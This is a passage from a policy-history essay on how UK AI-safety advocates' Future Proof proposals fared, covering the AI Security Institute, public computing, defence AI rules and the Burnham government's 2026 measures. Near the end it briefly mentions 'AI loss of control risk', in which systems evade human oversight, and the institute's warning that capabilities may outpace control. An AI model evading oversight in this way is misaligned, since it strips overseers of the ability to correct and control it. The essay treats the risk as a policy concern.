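The researchers had an interest in publicly thanking the ministry for particular promises, because this made it a little harder for officials to drop those promises and showed funders that the researchers' advice was having an effect. The government benefits from saying that it consulted widely and that its official advisers played the central role, which is the account in both the strategy and the council's minutes. The advocates' critics also gain from a high estimate of the advocates' influence, because lobbying is less of a concern if officials ignore it.

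### What would settle the question

Similar wording in the advocates' proposals and government documents is stronger evidence of influence when officials were unlikely to have written the same thing unaided. The mention of existential risks in a defence document is therefore stronger evidence than promises about testing or expertise. Similarities could also have arisen because Ord and colleagues, some of them former officials, chose some proposals that they had heard the government was already considering.

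Dated drafts would help most. If the AGI sentence was already in a draft from May 2021, *Future Proof* did not cause it, although private advice from the same people still might have. If it first appeared in July, after a meeting between CLTR and the Office for AI, the case that the report influenced it would be much stronger. Departments' comments before publication would show whether the sentence came from Number 10, the Cabinet Office or somewhere else. Records of the Office for AI's meetings with outsiders would show which advocates its staff had met, and when.

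Anyone can request these papers under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials can refuse to release material about how they made a policy, but they must weigh that against the public interest, and the argument for secrecy is weaker now that the policy is five years old. A department can also refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, so a request for the drafts of one page is more likely to succeed than one for every email about the strategy. The Ministry of Defence can also refuse on other grounds, such as national security. Papers not released this way should start to reach the National Archives in the early 2040s.

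For the Defence AI Strategy, a quicker check would be to read the comments that Whittlestone and her six co-authors sent to the ministry, which they presumably still have. If they are free to publish the comments, readers could see whether the phrase "extreme and even existential risks" was theirs or the ministry's.

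## What became of the Future Proof AI proposals

Ord and colleagues intended the eight AI proposals in *Future Proof* for the twelve months after publication. At the end of 2022, eighteen months after publication, the government had fully carried out none of them. By December 2026 it had committed far more money to AI safety and public computing than they had asked for, but had made hardly any progress on the proposals about weapons and military software.

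| Proposal | End of 2022 | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track AI progress | Officials had promised better monitoring, without a budget | A central risk team and the AI Security Institute do this | Strong: the institute publishes its findings |
| Technical experts in government | Officials had promised to evaluate existing expertise | Over a hundred at the institute | Strong: a minister's figure |
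| No AI in nuclear command | A promise of human control, but no ban on AI | The same | Published policy, but the systems are secret |
| Lifetime stress-testing | General promises about testing military AI | Pilots that use AI to find flaws in government systems | Mixed: no sign of regular testing throughout a system's life |
| New definition of autonomous weapons | A policy on human involvement, but no new definition | Still no official definition | Strong: ministers declined to adopt one |
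| Free computing for research | An independent review was under way | Researchers use national AI supercomputers | Strong: the machines are running |
| AI safety research | Older programmes on trustworthy systems | Several dedicated funds | Strong on sums, weaker on results |
| Defence Software Safety Authority | Not created | Not created, but the ministry has rules for military AI | Fairly strong: published rules and no announcement of a new body |

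### Tracking, expertise and testing

A government white paper proposed a central team in March 2023 to look for AI risks across the economy. By early 2024, the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had begun staffing it as the central AI risk function. The team is close to the small monitoring group that the advocates wanted, but it came more than two years after Future Proof.

The AI Security Institute does much more than measure AI progress, which is what Ord and colleagues wanted officials to do. Its main job became testing companies' models before release, which they had not proposed. Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the institute that November. According to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), the institute was the only body outside the United States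 to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. It has also convened over 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by more than thirty governments. Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI, so some of this praise comes from within the network.

MPs agree that the institute has expertise but worry that its powers are too weak. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. A company can refuse to hand over a new model or report an incident.

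In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). *Future Proof* had proposed spending £1.5 million a year on such experts, far too little to pay a hundred people, but it recommended spreading them across Parliament and several departments, so that an organisation using AI in policing or finance would have someone who could check it. A hundred specialists in one institute are probably better at studying the most advanced models, but they can't examine every system a department buys.

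The stress-testing proposal has fared less well. The government has run two pilots that use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in its own computer systems. They helped find and fix over a thousand, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But the advocates also wanted friendly hackers to attack AI systems, and to repeat the tests until each system was retired. Using AI to search ordinary software for weaknesses doesn't show how an AI system behaves when somebody tries to trick it.

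In a separate proposal, Ord and colleagues asked for £800,000 a year for a permanent team of experts to run disaster exercises. The first scenario they listed was a major cyberattack on British infrastructure. In November 2026 attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, thought the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. If the government had been stress-testing its systems since 2021, it would already have had much of the information this review has to collect.

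### Weapons and military software

In a policy statement published alongside its AI strategy in June 2022, the Ministry of Defence promised to keep human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording leaves room for AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which the advocates wanted to rule out entirely.

Britain went a little further that summer in a joint paper with France and the United States for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because an AI system that misreads radar data could mislead the leader who makes the final decision. But having an officer check the output of an AI warning system would satisfy the promise,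 so the advocates got less than they asked for. The governments also described the promise as long-standing policy, which makes it weak evidence that anyone had persuaded them.

The UK has made no visible commitment matching the other half of the proposal, which was to renounce cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems. The weaker norm, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, has gained more support internationally. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to it in November 2024.

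The old definition of autonomous weapons, which required something close to human intelligence, has lost its importance. In 2022 the ministry said instead that weapons which identify, select and attack targets needed "context-appropriate human involvement", wording that describes machines that exist. But in December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons, whose members included Des Browne, an endorser of *Future Proof*, reported that it was surprised to find the government had no working definition at all. The committee urged ministers to adopt one, and they declined. The advocates had wanted British diplomats to use the same terms as other countries, which having no definition does not achieve.

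The government has not set up the proposed Defence Software Safety Authority. Ord and colleagues had suggested that it issue its rules as a Joint Service Publication, the Ministry of Defence's usual form for instructions to the armed forces. In November 2024 the ministry published one on dependable AI, which requires those responsible for a system to assess its risks and keep testing it. The armed forces therefore have rules much like those the advocates wanted, but no specialist regulator to check compliance.

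### Computing

Public computing is the best example of a proposal that was already progressing before ChatGPT. The web page for the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) dates from 13 June 2022, more than five months before OpenAI released the chatbot. An independent panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who also worked at Google, asked for evidence that summer.

Members of the network submitted evidence to the government's Future of Compute Review. Heim and Anderljung (2022) gave GovAI's views in August in their submission, *Future of Compute Review*. Another submission, *Future of compute review*, from a group of AI governance experts, argued that the government had to manage the risks of AI that depends on large amounts of computing, as well as share the benefits. The review's panel reported on 6 March 2023 and recommended an AI Research Resource, a pool of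 computing for researchers. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review* that several of them had supported this idea in their evidence.

The network was not alone in wanting more computing power. University researchers had wanted it for years, the United States was already planning a similar resource, and ministers had promised in the 2021 AI strategy to review the country's computing needs. Whittlestone and her co-authors, who came from CLTR, CSER, GovAI and OpenAI, called the review a missed opportunity because it said too little about governing the use of powerful computers. Such governance mattered most to them and distinguished the network from others who wanted more computing power.

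The Chancellor confirmed investment in the Spring Budget that same month, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*. By the autumn the government had committed £300 million to the research resource, which paid for the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing plans, including £500 million for the resource. Within a year it decided instead to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

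The main reasons for expanding compute were growth and national independence. In his foreword to the government's formal response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which had proposed the expansion, Keir Starmer called AI the defining opportunity of the generation. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* has chapters on cutting-edge infrastructure and "sovereign, secure and sustainable capability". Safety researchers can use the machines, but so can people developing better AI, as Hilton had feared.

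### The sums

Some of the later spending is easy to set beside the requests, though the periods differ and the later money often covers more work.

| Subject | Requested in 2021 | Later commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and technical experts | £2.1m a year | £100m for the 2023 taskforce |
| Computing for research | £35m a year | £300m by late 2023, with more since |
| AI safety research | No sum | £59m for an ARIA programme and £15m for the Alignment Project |
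| Defence software body | £5m a year | No separate sum |

The taskforce's initial funding would have paid for the tracking team and the technical experts for more than 47 years. The first £300 million for computing would have covered about eight and a half years of the advocates' request.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that ordinary grant-makers might avoid. *Future Proof* had named it as one possible route for safety funding before it opened. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme tries to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. In 2025, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with contributions from companies and foundations. Before ChatGPT, the main public effort was a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, which began in 2020 and so was not a result of *Future Proof*.

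The Budget of November 2026 gave another £500 million to testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Together these sums would have paid for more than sixteen years of every AI proposal that had a price in *Future Proof*. They are the largest recent figures but also the hardest to interpret, because the government hasn't said how much will go to testing AI models and how much to protecting school computers from ordinary criminals.

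### ChatGPT and the events of 2023

This money does not prove that the advocates had persuaded anybody, because the civilian proposals grew to many times their original size only after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A more modest claim is that, because of the advocates, officials already had ideas and knew whom to call when ministers suddenly wanted to act.

The speed of the change in 2023 suggests that the proposals don't deserve much of the credit. In the white paper of 29 March, the government still treated existential risk from AGI as an improbable risk for its central team to monitor. Ten weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4 and an open letter demanding a six-month pause in AI development had come out shortly before the white paper, too late to change it because officials had been drafting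 it for months. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Sunak met the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the end of that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

The advocates had been making similar arguments in Whitehall for three years before those ten weeks, so a more recent development more easily explains the sudden change. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote at the time that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had drawn public attention in a way no earlier advance in AI had.

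The defence proposals also suggest that ChatGPT mattered more than the advocates' groundwork. The ministry adopted its language on nuclear weapons and human involvement in 2022 and has barely changed it since. ChatGPT gave ministers a very strong reason to find out what chatbots could do, but no obvious reason to define an autonomous weapon. If the groundwork had been the main cause, the defence proposals should have advanced too, since the network had seen drafts of the defence strategy. This comparison isn't decisive, because defence ministries have their own reasons for resisting outside limits.

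Other countries provide a rougher test of the advocacy's effect. The United States announced an AI safety institute in the same week as the summit, and Japan and Singapore had institutes within about seven months. Neither Japan nor Singapore had a lobby like CLTR and its allies, so a government evidently didn't need one to respond to ChatGPT. But Britain moved first and spent more, with £100 million against roughly $10 million for the American institute in its first year. The early advocacy might explain some of that lead, but so might DeepMind's presence in London, Sunak's enthusiasm for technology, or his wish to find Britain a role after Brexit.

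By then, others were also advising ministers. In June 2023, the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* called for multi-decade investment in science and technology and a taskforce reporting directly to the Prime Minister. Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague backed it, and together they could reach far more politicians than a small think tank.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two years earlier, CLTR had been trying to get that idea into UK planning documents. CLTR and GovAI were invited, but so were the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mainly on AI's present effects on people.

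The groundwork argument is strongest for the summit's subject. Sunak's government chose catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, when a government new to AI could have chosen jobs, copyright or misinformation, which worried many more voters. Officials had already accepted in the 2021 strategy that catastrophic risks deserved attention, which would have made the choice easier to defend. But the laboratories and the taskforce's new advisers were also pressing for this focus in 2023, so even here the advocates share the credit.

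### People who moved into government

Jade Leung's career is the clearest link between the network and the later institutions. She led research and partnerships at GovAI before working at OpenAI and serving on CLTR's board. In autumn 2023 she joined the government's taskforce, and she became chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of it. The institute tracked AI progress and hired technical experts, both of which she had earlier asked the government to do. In 2025 Starmer also made her his adviser on AI.

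Her appointment shows that the government valued the network's expertise, and it gave ideas from 2021 a direct route into policy, but it doesn't show that lobbying created the job. Ministers set up the taskforce after ChatGPT's release, and almost any government building such a body would have wanted her, because very few people in Britain had both studied AI governance and worked at a leading AI company. Her appointment is better evidence for the value of the Oxford research groups, which had trained people in a subject hardly anyone else studied, than for the value of briefing ministers.

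Markus Anderljung, who worked with Leung on the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, has been on secondment to the Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist. His GovAI biography gives no date. If he was there between 2019 and 2022, he could have commented on documents from inside the government, which would matter more for the dispute over early influence than anything Leung did later. But secondments are a normal way for officials to borrow expertise, and his doesn't show that he changed any text.

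The institute's leaders have also come from outside the Oxford and Cambridge research centres. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's first chair, was a technology investor who had published a long article warning about "God-like AI". Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's present directors, came through Conservative politics. He advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove alongside Dominic Cummings, and later advised Sunak on AI.

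### Policy under the Burnham government

Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. He has said he had to be persuaded that AI needed its own cabinet minister (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*), but he gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

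On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced its first set of measures. The government would consider how to report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the regime in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would also prepare for incidents involving autonomous AI agents, and look at protecting hospitals and utilities from "AI loss of control risk", in which systems evade human oversight. The advocates had struggled to get a very similar danger onto the government's risk lists.

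On 29 November, the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

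Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and set out four principles:

- People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

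He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

None of the four principles is yet law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI, and Narayan has promised only to legislate "wherever necessary". Labour, in office since 2024, promised in its manifesto that year to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) had already asked in October whether a body without legal powers was still fit for purpose.

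The MPs listed ten gaps. They wanted evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reporting, and for the government to have a legal right to examine models and the power to stop a deployment. These demands are very close to Hilton's 2019 plan for regulating AI companies, the advocates' most ambitious idea, which they had left out of their best-known report. The MPs had no particular interest in the far future and probably reached these demands independently, since nuclear power and aviation have been regulated this way for decades.

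When Andy Burnham presented his principles, he thanked Rishi Sunak by name for the institute on which his policy relies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).
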